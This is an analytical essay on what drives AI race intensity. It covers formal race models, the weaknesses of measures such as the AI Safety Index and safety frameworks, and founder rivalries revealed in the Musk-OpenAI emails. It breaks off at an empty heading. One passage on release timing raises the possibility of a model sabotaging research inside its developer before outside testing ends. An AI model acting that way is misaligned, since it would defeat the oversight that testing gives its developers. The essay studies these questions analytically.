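# How culture, founders, company structure and national norms affect the intensity of the AI race

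## What does it mean for one AI company to race harder than another?

An AI race is a competition in which developers expect large rewards for building more capable AI before others do. A small number of companies now compete this way. They train large general-purpose models, depend on scarce advanced chips, recruit from the same pool of researchers and watch one another's releases closely. Several say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Companies whose models are among the most capable of the day are called frontier companies.

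These companies do similar work but have different origins. One began as a non-profit laboratory and another grew out of a hedge fund, while others belong to advertising or e-commerce groups. Their founders give different reasons for building AI, their staff disagree about its dangers, and they answer to different governments. Each also has its own corporate culture, meaning the shared beliefs and habits that determine what is normal, praised or punished in the company. People dispute whether any of these differences makes a company race harder, because all the companies face similar competitive pressure, which alone might explain what they do.

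Nine companies supply most of the evidence:

| Company | Home | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory; makes ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | United States | Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021; makes Claude |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom and United States | The AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; makes Gemini |
| Meta | United States | Owns Facebook and Instagram; released the Llama models |
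| xAI | United States | Elon Musk launched it in 2023; makes Grok |
| Mistral | France | A Paris start-up of 2023 that publishes the weights of many of its models |
| DeepSeek | China | Grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer; released the reasoning model R1 in 2025 |
| Alibaba | China | An e-commerce and cloud group; makes the Qwen models |
| Z.ai | China | Grew out of Tsinghua University under the name Zhipu; makes the GLM models |

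### Speed, spending and caution

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object to calling AI competition a race because it has no finish line, and because knowledge leaks so fast that a leader's advances often help its competitors advance too. The first objection is weak. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, allow for a perpetual race in which companies compete to stay ahead. These companies still have reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small. The second objection is more serious, since a lead that disappears in months is worth less. But people race for the rewards they expect, even when those expectations are exaggerated.

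Race intensity is how much a company gives up, especially in testing and caution, to move faster relative to rivals. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week. The first had twice as many chips as the second and ran its full set of safety tests. The second cut testing from six weeks to two because a competitor had announced a launch. The second company raced harder because only it gave up caution for speed, even though both moved equally fast and the first may well have spent more.

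Speed alone is therefore a poor sign of racing, because it has to be compared with a baseline. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) proposes using the pace that companies would keep under a common rule that binds them all and maximizes their joint payoff. Under this measure, only speed above that pace counts as racing. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three companies advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when racing, with a 75% probability of catastrophe on the way, and 69 months under the common rule, with a probability of about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a worked example, so the figures don't describe any actual company.

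Spending is an even less reliable sign of how hard a company is racing, since one that spends billions on data centres may be racing hard or barely racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of firms. When there are few competitors, extra money can make the outcome safer. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that such firms "have room to pursue both safety and new capability".

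The remaining case is cutting caution, where the motive matters as well as the act. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines an unsafe development race as one in which competitive incentives lead teams to take risks that society would consider irresponsible. Companies can also take such risks without a rival. As Askell and colleagues point out, customers can seldom judge how safe an AI system is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, so even a monopolist has reason to do too little about safety. Taking those risks without competitive pressure is carelessness, and it becomes racing to the extent that the company would have been more careful without a rival.

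Delay is just as ambiguous, because a firm can release late out of self-interest too. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model in which the advantage of moving first can push firms to release too early, but a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known formal account of the trade-off. It reduces an AI race to a few quantities.

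Each team has a capability, c. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later paper that uses the model, interprets c as the speed that a team's talent, money and other resources would allow if it took no precautions. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety reduces its speed by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

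A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e stands for enmity, which is how much worse the team considers a rival's win than its own. If e is 0, the team does not mind who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let D be the leader's advantage. The leader has chosen safety s. The follower has two options:

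1. It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e, so losing is worth s(1 − e).
2. It can undercut. To get the higher score it must make up the whole gap by dropping its own safety below s − D. Since its payoff from winning equals its safety level, winning is worth at most s − D.

The follower stays put as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, since its own payoff is s, so it goes up to that limit and no further. Safety cannot exceed 1, and the result is

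s = min(1, D/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, in which the top team's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With the lead fixed at D = 0.2, less hostility lets the leader take more precautions and still win. At e = 1, the leader's safety level can be no higher than 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. At e = 0.4, it can be as high as 0.5, because the follower then gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by losing and just under 0.3 by undercutting the leader on safety. At e = 0.2, the leader can take every precaution, and the chance of disaster falls to zero. The teams and their talent are the same in all three cases.

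Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the e in D/e comes from the follower's calculation, so the leader's own enmity does not affect the result. In this version of the race, a company with no hostility will cut its precautions if the company behind it cannot bear to lose. One company's culture may therefore affect another company's conduct.

The report also covers a race in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If n teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and µ, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en) when that is below 1, where e is enmity. With µ = 1, five teams and e = 0.5, safety is 0.4. Doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves it to 0.2. If the model is anywhere near right, attitudes could matter as much as market structure. This race is also never more dangerous than those in which teams know more, because a team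 that can see a rival close behind has a definite reason to take risks.

The model is very simple: it assumes that there is one prize, won at a single moment, that everyone agrees on how dangerous a given shortcut is, and that each team decides as if it were a single person. It also gives no way to measure e in a real company. It is still useful because it shows which quantities a culture would have to change to affect the race.

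### Where culture could enter

Enmity depends on how much a company thinks its own victory (W), a rival's victory (L) and a disaster (X) are each worth. The model rescales these values so that W becomes 1 and X becomes 0, which makes enmity equal to (W − L)/(W − X). If W = 10, L = 6 and X = 0, enmity is 0.4, as in the example. Culture, broadly defined to include founders and national norms, could affect these three values and three things outside the formula.

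- The value placed on winning. If people in the company come to see victory as worth 20 instead of 10, enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.7, though nobody's opinion of the rival has changed. A belief that the first company to reach AGI will shape history would do this, and so might large shareholdings.
- Dislike of the rival. If L falls from 6 to 0, enmity rises to 1. A founder's grudge could lower L, but so could a sincere conviction that the other company, or the other country, would misuse the technology.
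- The perceived risk. A company that thinks a disaster much worse than losing has a lower X: at X = −10, enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader in the example can be fully safe. People may also misjudge how likely a disaster is. Suppose the follower believes that every chance of disaster is a fifth smaller than it really is. Undercutting now looks cheaper to it, and by the same algebra the leader's affordable safety drops from 0.5 to 0.25.
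- Beliefs about what rivals are doing. A leader that puts its lead at 0.1 when it is really 0.2 will choose a safety level of 0.25 where 0.5 would have been enough. Companies keep much of their work private, so habits of interpretation, such as assuming that a silent competitor must be close, have plenty of room.
- The freedom to act on a worry. The model has no place for this, since a team in it simply picks s. In a company, someone has to notice a problem and report it, and someone with authority has to accept a delay. Staff may rate the risk high while the company behaves as though it were low.

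Askell and colleagues, all three at OpenAI when they wrote, were more optimistic about such motives. They treat companies as caring only about profit, call this a kind of worst case, and argue that other motives will rarely push against responsible development. The first two items above suggest otherwise. Rivalry and a sense of destiny are not profit motives, and both push towards haste.

### Trust and shared expectations

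Their argument about cooperation is stronger, and it gives beliefs about rivals a precise role. To cooperate, in their sense, is to keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety while continuing to compete on everything else. Suppose a company thinks that its rival will do so with probability p. Call its payoff a if both are careful, b if it is careful alone, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. Being careful is the better choice when

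pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Five things therefore favour caution: high trust (p), a large shared gain when everyone is careful (a), little to lose from being careful alone (b), little to gain from exploiting a careful rival (c), and a bad outcome when everyone cuts corners (d). Enmity discourages caution, as Askell and colleagues note, because it makes losing worse for a careful company.

How much trust can achieve depends on the four payoffs. Suppose a = 3, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 1. A company should then be careful whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. Two pairs of companies with identical payoffs could therefore settle into different habits, one careful and the other reckless, because each company sees its rival behave as it expected. If c rises to 4, a company gains more by exploiting a careful rival than by matching its care. Cutting corners is then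 the better choice whatever the rival does, so no amount of trust is enough. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Repeated dealings can turn it back into something like the first game, since a company that cheats now may face retaliation later.

A company that visibly trusts a rival more also gives the rival grounds to trust it in return. Open suspicion reduces trust in the same way, which is why Askell and colleagues warn against needlessly adversarial talk about AI development. They cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. In the terms of the race model, OpenAI was declaring low enmity towards safety-conscious rivals, though the value of that promise depends on whether the rivals believe it.

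More recent theory supports the idea that the same competition can end in different ways. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximizing firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by deliberately limiting how fast capability grows so that safeguards can keep up. If the risk is low, only racing can last, and if it is high, only pacing can. In between, either can last, and the payoffs do not determine which one occurs. The firms' expectations could determine it, and culture partly shapes those expectations. Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms also count the losses a disaster would inflict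 on society.

### The case that values make no difference

Many industry insiders think competition favors companies that move fast, whatever anyone's values. In their view, a company that stops to test loses customers to one that didn't, then investors, then the researchers who want to work on the best models. After this happens a few times, the leading companies are those that hurried, and the careful ones have either fallen behind or learned to hurry too.

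Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as the classic prisoner's dilemma. Taken literally, this means that each company does better by not slowing down, even if it trusts the others to do so.

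Even a company whose leader wants to slow down seems to be under pressure to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, and sets out three steps towards pacing. Anthropic commits to taking the first step, admitting outside evaluators, on its own. Only the second and third steps limit the rate of progress, and they require agreement among companies and then among governments. Gan's model suggests that one company adopting the slower pace alone would achieve less than hoped, because the others would slow only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, with enough competitors, firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, since a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not.

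The testimony deserves weight because these people have felt the pressure, but a company would probably give the same excuse if the pressure were weaker than it claimed. Selection also works through companies failing, which may take a long time, since a laboratory inside Alphabet, Meta or Alibaba can trail for years without running out of money. Companies can all be under pressure and still respond to it differently. The strong version of the argument rules this out for companies with similar funds, chips and race position (how far each is ahead of or behind its closest rival). On that version, they will cut the same corners, whoever founded them and whatever their staff believe. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) lends this some support, since players in its simplified race tended to take fewer risks when ahead than when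 behind.

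## How can racing and company culture be measured?

Researchers need separate measures of racing and culture to find out whether companies under equal pressure cut the same corners. Otherwise they could argue in a circle, calling a company's culture reckless because it rushed a launch and then blaming the rushed launch on that culture.

Measuring race intensity exactly would require knowing how careful a company would have been without rivals. Nobody can observe that, so outsiders have to rely on dates, headcounts and documents.

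### Release dates

The time between releases is the easiest measure to obtain because companies announce their launches. But short gaps may only reflect a large supply of chips, and long gaps may have nothing to do with caution. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release. Anyone tracking the availability of Anthropic's best model would have recorded a pause that the company did not choose.

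It is also unclear what counts as a release. Google DeepMind has a safety framework, a set of published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do if they appear. The company told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, that Gemini 3 Pro was its most recent "new" flagship model under this framework, although it had since released Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company could call a large advance a minor update to look unhurried, or call a minor update a large advance to impress investors.

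The time from the end of training to release is more informative, because a company in a hurry would probably shorten its final safety tests. But companies rarely publish the date training ended, and training often has no clear end. For example, Google DeepMind made small changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the last round of safety evaluations and the launch. A company could make its testing period look longer by choosing an early end date for training and calling the later work polishing.

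The release date is also ambiguous, because a company can use a model widely before launching it. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5, its flagship at the time, only after many teams in the company had the model for normal use. If a model can do harm inside a company, for instance by sabotaging research, the time for testing ended when those teams got the model, before the public launch, and the outside tests finished too late.

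In a crowded field, companies often release models within days of a rival's launch by chance. A short delay therefore doesn't by itself show that one company reacted to another, even though it looks like the most direct evidence of racing. Suppose nine companies each release three major models a year, at random times. Any one company's eight rivals then launch 24 models a year between them, so about 37% of releases would come within a week after a rival's launch even if no company were reacting to another.

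A company can respond to a rival's launch without becoming less cautious. For example, it may keep a fully tested model ready and launch it on a day that spoils the rival's publicity. It could also announce a model at once and release it weeks later, so the measured delay depends on whether the response is dated from the announcement or the release. Better evidence would be that managers brought a launch date forward or dropped a test after hearing of a rival's plans. Such evidence is in internal schedules and messages, which become public mainly through leaks and lawsuits.

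### Testing time, safety staff and promises

There are few traceable figures on how long outside testing lasts. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was more than two weeks and at most three. Anthropic and Meta returned the survey but gave no duration, and Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no such testing. Each figure describes a single release, so neither shows whether testing has become shorter over time.

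The duration of testing also doesn't show how much access testers had. OpenAI gave evaluators a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and showed its written reasoning to those who needed it. Google DeepMind switched off the safety filters relevant to each tester's field. Both companies limited the number of queries. Two weeks with a model that lacks refusal training may reveal more than two months with the public version. Testers' own capacity also matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did not test GPT-5.5 directly because it was short of capacity and already had a longer project under way with OpenAI.

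A company that wanted a good figure could give testers an early version for a long time, choose lenient testers, or keep control of what they publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) searched twelve companies' frameworks and found no commitment to let outside evaluators report without suppression.

Safety headcounts are even scarcer. The institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on AI safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. Olson (2026) roughly estimates in the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. That may be a fair picture of the industry, but it does not help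 compare companies.

Even an accurate count of safety staff would depend on who qualifies. The term could cover both someone who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes and someone who studies whether future models could deceive their developers. A company could also raise its share of safety staff by renaming a team. Headcounts also don't measure the staff's authority, which matters more when a launch is close. For example, OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

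Companies' safety promises are a more direct measure of race intensity. When a company writes down how it will behave if a model turns out to be dangerous, researchers can compare its later conduct with that commitment. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided promises to pause.

But a tally of broken promises favors companies that never made any. By the time of Stelling and colleagues' study, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published the frameworks they had pledged at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published frameworks either, but their record would look cleaner because they had never signed the pledge. Vague promises, such as a statement that a company "may consider" a pause, are also hard to break. Some revisions may be sensible responses to new knowledge, but Stelling and colleagues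 complain that outsiders cannot easily distinguish these from a retreat without change logs and stated reasons.

### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison of the nine companies. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged these grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), within each domain and then across the domains.

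| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | No |
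| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

None of the 37 indicators measures speed, so reversing the order of this table would not show which companies race hardest. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest scores, as racing towards AI that improves itself. DeepSeek is near the bottom, yet it had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose the companies.

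The scores also cannot distinguish racing from carelessness. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. They might run few safety tests even without rivals. A company could also earn the top score despite having given up a great deal of caution to keep pace with rivals.

The index measures openness as well as safety practice. Ten of the indicators are about information sharing, and in the other domains the reviewers relied mainly on public documents. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. The five companies that returned its survey received the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but the answers may also have raised their grades. Z.ai returned the survey and scored 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not. One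 indicator records whether a company returned the survey. Another records whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though a company can reject that policy and still test its models thoroughly.

Changes between editions might be more informative than the scores themselves, because they compare a company with its own past. Since the winter 2025 edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. xAI may have become less careful, but some of its fall could come from changes in the evidence and the indicators. It failed to return the survey for the first time, and the institute had just added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, to a domain in which xAI now has an F. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts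 disagreed, which also limits statistical tests of the scores.

### Asking the staff

One way to measure a company's culture is to ask the people who work there, but the results depend heavily on who answers. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) collected the values that the large American companies in the S&P 500 advertised on their websites. Of these companies, 85% advertised values, most often innovation (80%), followed by integrity and respect (70%). The paper found no detectable link between advertised values and profitability, market valuation or the frequency of class-action lawsuits, although customers were more satisfied with companies that advertised integrity. An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), reported that advertised values were uncorrelated with the values that employees held, and even with those of managers.

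Employees' observations were more informative. The economists obtained surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute covering 679 companies and about 410,000 full-time employees. They measured perceived integrity using two statements that employees rated from 1 to 5. One was "Management's actions match its words", and the other was about whether managers were honest and ethical in business. Where perceived integrity was one standard deviation higher, profitability was 0.09 standard deviations higher, and Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, was 0.19 standard deviations higher. These correlations are modest, and success may itself make employees think better of their managers.

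Mood also distorts survey scores, because contented employees tend to give high marks to everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. The score employees give for management's integrity therefore reflects both their real opinion and this halo. To separate the two, Guiso and colleagues chose a statement with little connection to integrity, "This is a physically safe place to work". Its score contains the same halo, so including it in the analysis removes much of the halo's influence.

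Suppose employees at one company give it 4.5 for integrity and 4.8 for physical safety, while those at another give 4.0 and 4.3. The half-point difference in integrity could be due entirely to general mood, since the physical safety ratings differ by the same amount. If both companies had 4.8 for physical safety, mood would be a much weaker explanation. In the actual data, the link between integrity and performance remained after correcting for mood in this way. This correction would be especially useful at AI companies, where rapidly rising share values could make employees rate their employer more generously.

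An outside body could use the same method to study racing by asking random samples of employees whether managers would postpone a launch if someone found a serious fault the week before. The Future of Life Institute's survey instead questions the companies themselves, which have an interest in looking good.

Staff surveys have weaknesses too. The companies in the American data had applied to be on a list of the best employers, so badly run ones may not have applied, and only about 60% of the invited employees responded. At an AI company, employees with large shareholdings may not want to criticise it, and managers could hint at the answers they want.

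### Studying what executives say

Researchers can also study a company's culture without its cooperation by analysing the language its leaders use. *Measuring Corporate Culture Using Machine Learning* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2021) analysed 209,480 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with financial analysts. It scored companies on innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork, covering 62,664 company-years between 2001 and 2018.

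Their program treats words as similar if they tend to appear near the same neighbours. A 2018 draft of the paper gives a simplified example with three words and five possible neighbours: "share", "fruitful", "joint", "oversight" and "proper". Counting how often each neighbour appears near each word produces three lists:

- collective: (4, 5, 5, 0, 1)
- partnership: (3, 6, 7, 0, 0)
- governance: (0, 0, 1, 10, 9)

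The program compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which for counts like these ranges from 0 if the lists have no neighbours in common to 1 if they have the same proportions. "Collective" and "partnership" score 0.97, while "collective" and "governance" score 0.13. The program starts with a few words for each value and adds the words most similar to them. The words for innovation include "agility" and "nimbleness". A company's score for a value depends on how often that value's words come up in its calls.

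In the published version, the scores correlate with several business outcomes, including risk-taking. Someone could build a similar dictionary for haste or caution and apply it to AI companies. However, private companies hold no earnings calls, and a call by Alphabet or Alibaba covers the whole group, not just its AI laboratory. Interviews and blog posts could replace the calls, but a company could easily game this measure by having its leaders talk more about safety. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers already see a gap between leaders' reassuring statements and company conduct at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

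Researchers have also counted culture-related words in employees' anonymous reviews on job sites. Employees choose whether to write these reviews, so a few angry leavers can dominate the picture of a small laboratory, and a company can encourage its happier employees to post. The results also depend on whose descriptions are used. *Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI* (2023) used generative AI to compare analysts' reports, earnings calls and employee reviews, and found systematic differences between how analysts saw a company's culture and how its executives and employees did.

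### Scoring official documents

Safety frameworks are another source of evidence, and they deal directly with safety culture, the part of corporate culture that governs how people notice, report and act on risks. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a smaller developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and the scores cover only what companies have written, not what they do.

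Some of the criteria concern risk culture, which in this study covers the example set by leaders, employees' awareness of risks and their freedom to speak up. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on these criteria. xAI and Anthropic both scored 50%, and only the chipmaker NVIDIA scored higher. If documents were a good guide to culture, xAI should have been about as careful as Anthropic.

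The index gives very different results, with 2.66 for Anthropic and 0.65, an F, for xAI. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and its reviewers noted that the company's framework does not define who has the authority to make decisions. xAI pays outsiders to find conventional security flaws in its products, but the scheme excludes the behaviour of its models. Stelling and colleagues themselves note that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, yet released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of the framework had also contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained them.

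Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. A mark of 50% means only that a framework addresses a subject moderately well, and xAI's framework scored just 16% overall, so the rest of it was weak. The index has no separate grade for safety culture, which the institute admits is hard to measure. Its evidence is also several months more recent, and xAI could have become less careful in the meantime. But Grok 4 came out in the same summer as the final framework, so xAI's practice fell short of the framework from the start.

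## Do founders' motives and rivalries speed up the race?

Founders' private messages can reveal more about a company's culture than what it publishes, which is a poor guide. Many messages from OpenAI's founders are now public because Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, helped start OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018. In 2024 he accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose to make money.

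The trial, held in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, ended without a ruling on who was right. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Musk and Altman both testified, and each had an interest in making his own motives look better than the other's. The emails are better evidence because most of their writers probably never expected a jury to read them, although lawyers on both sides chose which ones to present.

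### Companies founded on distrust

In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and the researchers could earn as much as at a start-up.

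Musk's own account is more personal. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life, and that OpenAI exists because of that insult. This is probably not the full explanation, since Altman had his own reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk also described Google as having all the money, computers and talent in AI at the time, which could have worried even someone on good terms with Page.

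Musk's distrust led him to put about $38 million into OpenAI. According to The Standard's *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle*, his involvement also helped attract top researchers such as Ilya Sutskever, who became chief scientist.

OpenAI's founders did not plan to join a race. In November 2015, Brockman wrote that he hoped OpenAI would be a neutral group and would turn the conversation towards humanity winning, whichever company was ahead. Within weeks, Altman heard that DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought in 2014, was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. The day after its launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. By February 2016, Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news", which counts as strong enmity in the race model.

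That month Musk also told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". OpenAI was well behind, so the advice may have done little harm at the time. But a company that keeps overestimating its competitors after taking the lead will give up precautions it could have taken without falling behind.

OpenAI's founders soon distrusted one another too. In September 2017, during negotiations over a new for-profit company, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He agreed with Musk that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, might create an "AGI dictatorship", but objected that the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator too. Musk broke off the talks the same day. Altman testified that Musk later left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman cited as evidence a December 2018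 email in which Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of mattering against DeepMind unless it changed dramatically.

Anthropic came out of a second split, which Reuters traced in a 2026 account published by Daily Sabah. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues to start a company that promised to put safety first, and many OpenAI employees took this as a rebuke to Altman. Musk launched xAI in 2023 as a competitor to OpenAI, according to PBS. When Altman told Musk that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt, Musk apologized but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake" (Fortune, 2026).

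Unlike OpenAI, xAI was a for-profit company from the start. Musk had been moving toward that structure for years. In a December 2016 email to staff at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, he wrote that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake. According to The News International's *The email that can sink Musk's case against OpenAI*, his reasons were urgency and competition from DeepMind. He had wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to a profit-seeking giant, but within a year his fear of that giant had made him doubt the non-profit structure meant to set OpenAI apart.

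Two more OpenAI leaders, Sutskever and the former technology chief Mira Murati, later founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, respectively. Both gave evidence at the trial that cast doubt on Altman's honesty, but this doesn't prove that they started competitors because they distrusted him. Other competitors began without a feud. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba's laboratory grew out of a cloud business.

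### "Someone will build it, so better us"

In a 2015 email, Altman made an argument that many founders have used since: somebody will build AGI whatever one person decides, and the world will be safer if the founder gets there before the current leaders do. A founder who believes both claims can fear AI and still feel obliged to build it.

Even if both claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a new company also changes how the others behave. Suppose a founder believes that AGI carries a 50% chance of disaster if an existing company builds it and 30% if her own does. She gives herself a 20% chance of winning. If her arrival left everyone else's conduct unchanged, it would cut the overall risk by 4 percentage points, to 46%. But her rivals now have one more competitor to beat, and they still win 80% of the time. If they respond by cutting enough corners to raise their own risk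 from 50% to 55%, the benefit disappears:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 55% = 50%.

If the increase is any larger, founding the safer company makes a disaster more likely, even though the founder was right about how careful she would be. The race model suggests the increase could be larger. When no team in the model knows its own or its rivals' capability and enmity is 0.5, adding a sixth team raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 67%. The model is crude, but a founder deciding whether to start a company could easily overlook this effect.

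Overconfidence makes starting a company look even better. If the same founder wrongly gave herself a 50% chance of winning, she would think her company worthwhile even if it raised her rivals' risk by almost 20 points. Selection adds to the problem, because many people may do this calculation but only those who get a favourable answer start companies. Founders will therefore tend to overrate their chances or their carefulness, even if the people who considered starting a company were unbiased on average.

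The argument can also be repeated indefinitely, because founders see their new laboratory as a safeguard against the others, while everyone else sees another developer they may not trust. OpenAI was founded as a counterweight to Google, and five years later Amodei and his colleagues left it for their own reasons and went on to found Anthropic.

There is also a good case for having rival companies. A single company with no rivals could still neglect safety, as Askell and colleagues point out, and would hold a great deal of power. Altman says that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). A careful laboratory can also study the most capable models directly and set an example to others.

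But some of these benefits don't require a company to be in front. OpenAI's 2018 charter argued otherwise, saying that the company had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. A company that wanted only to study safety might be content to stay a year behind the leader, but one that accepts the charter's reasoning has to keep up, which gives it a reason to race.

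Founders also have a motive to believe the argument, since it lets them see the pursuit of wealth and fame as a duty. In the September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from questioning Musk's demand for control. They were unusually frank, but they are probably not the only founders with mixed motives.

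### What the founders are said to want

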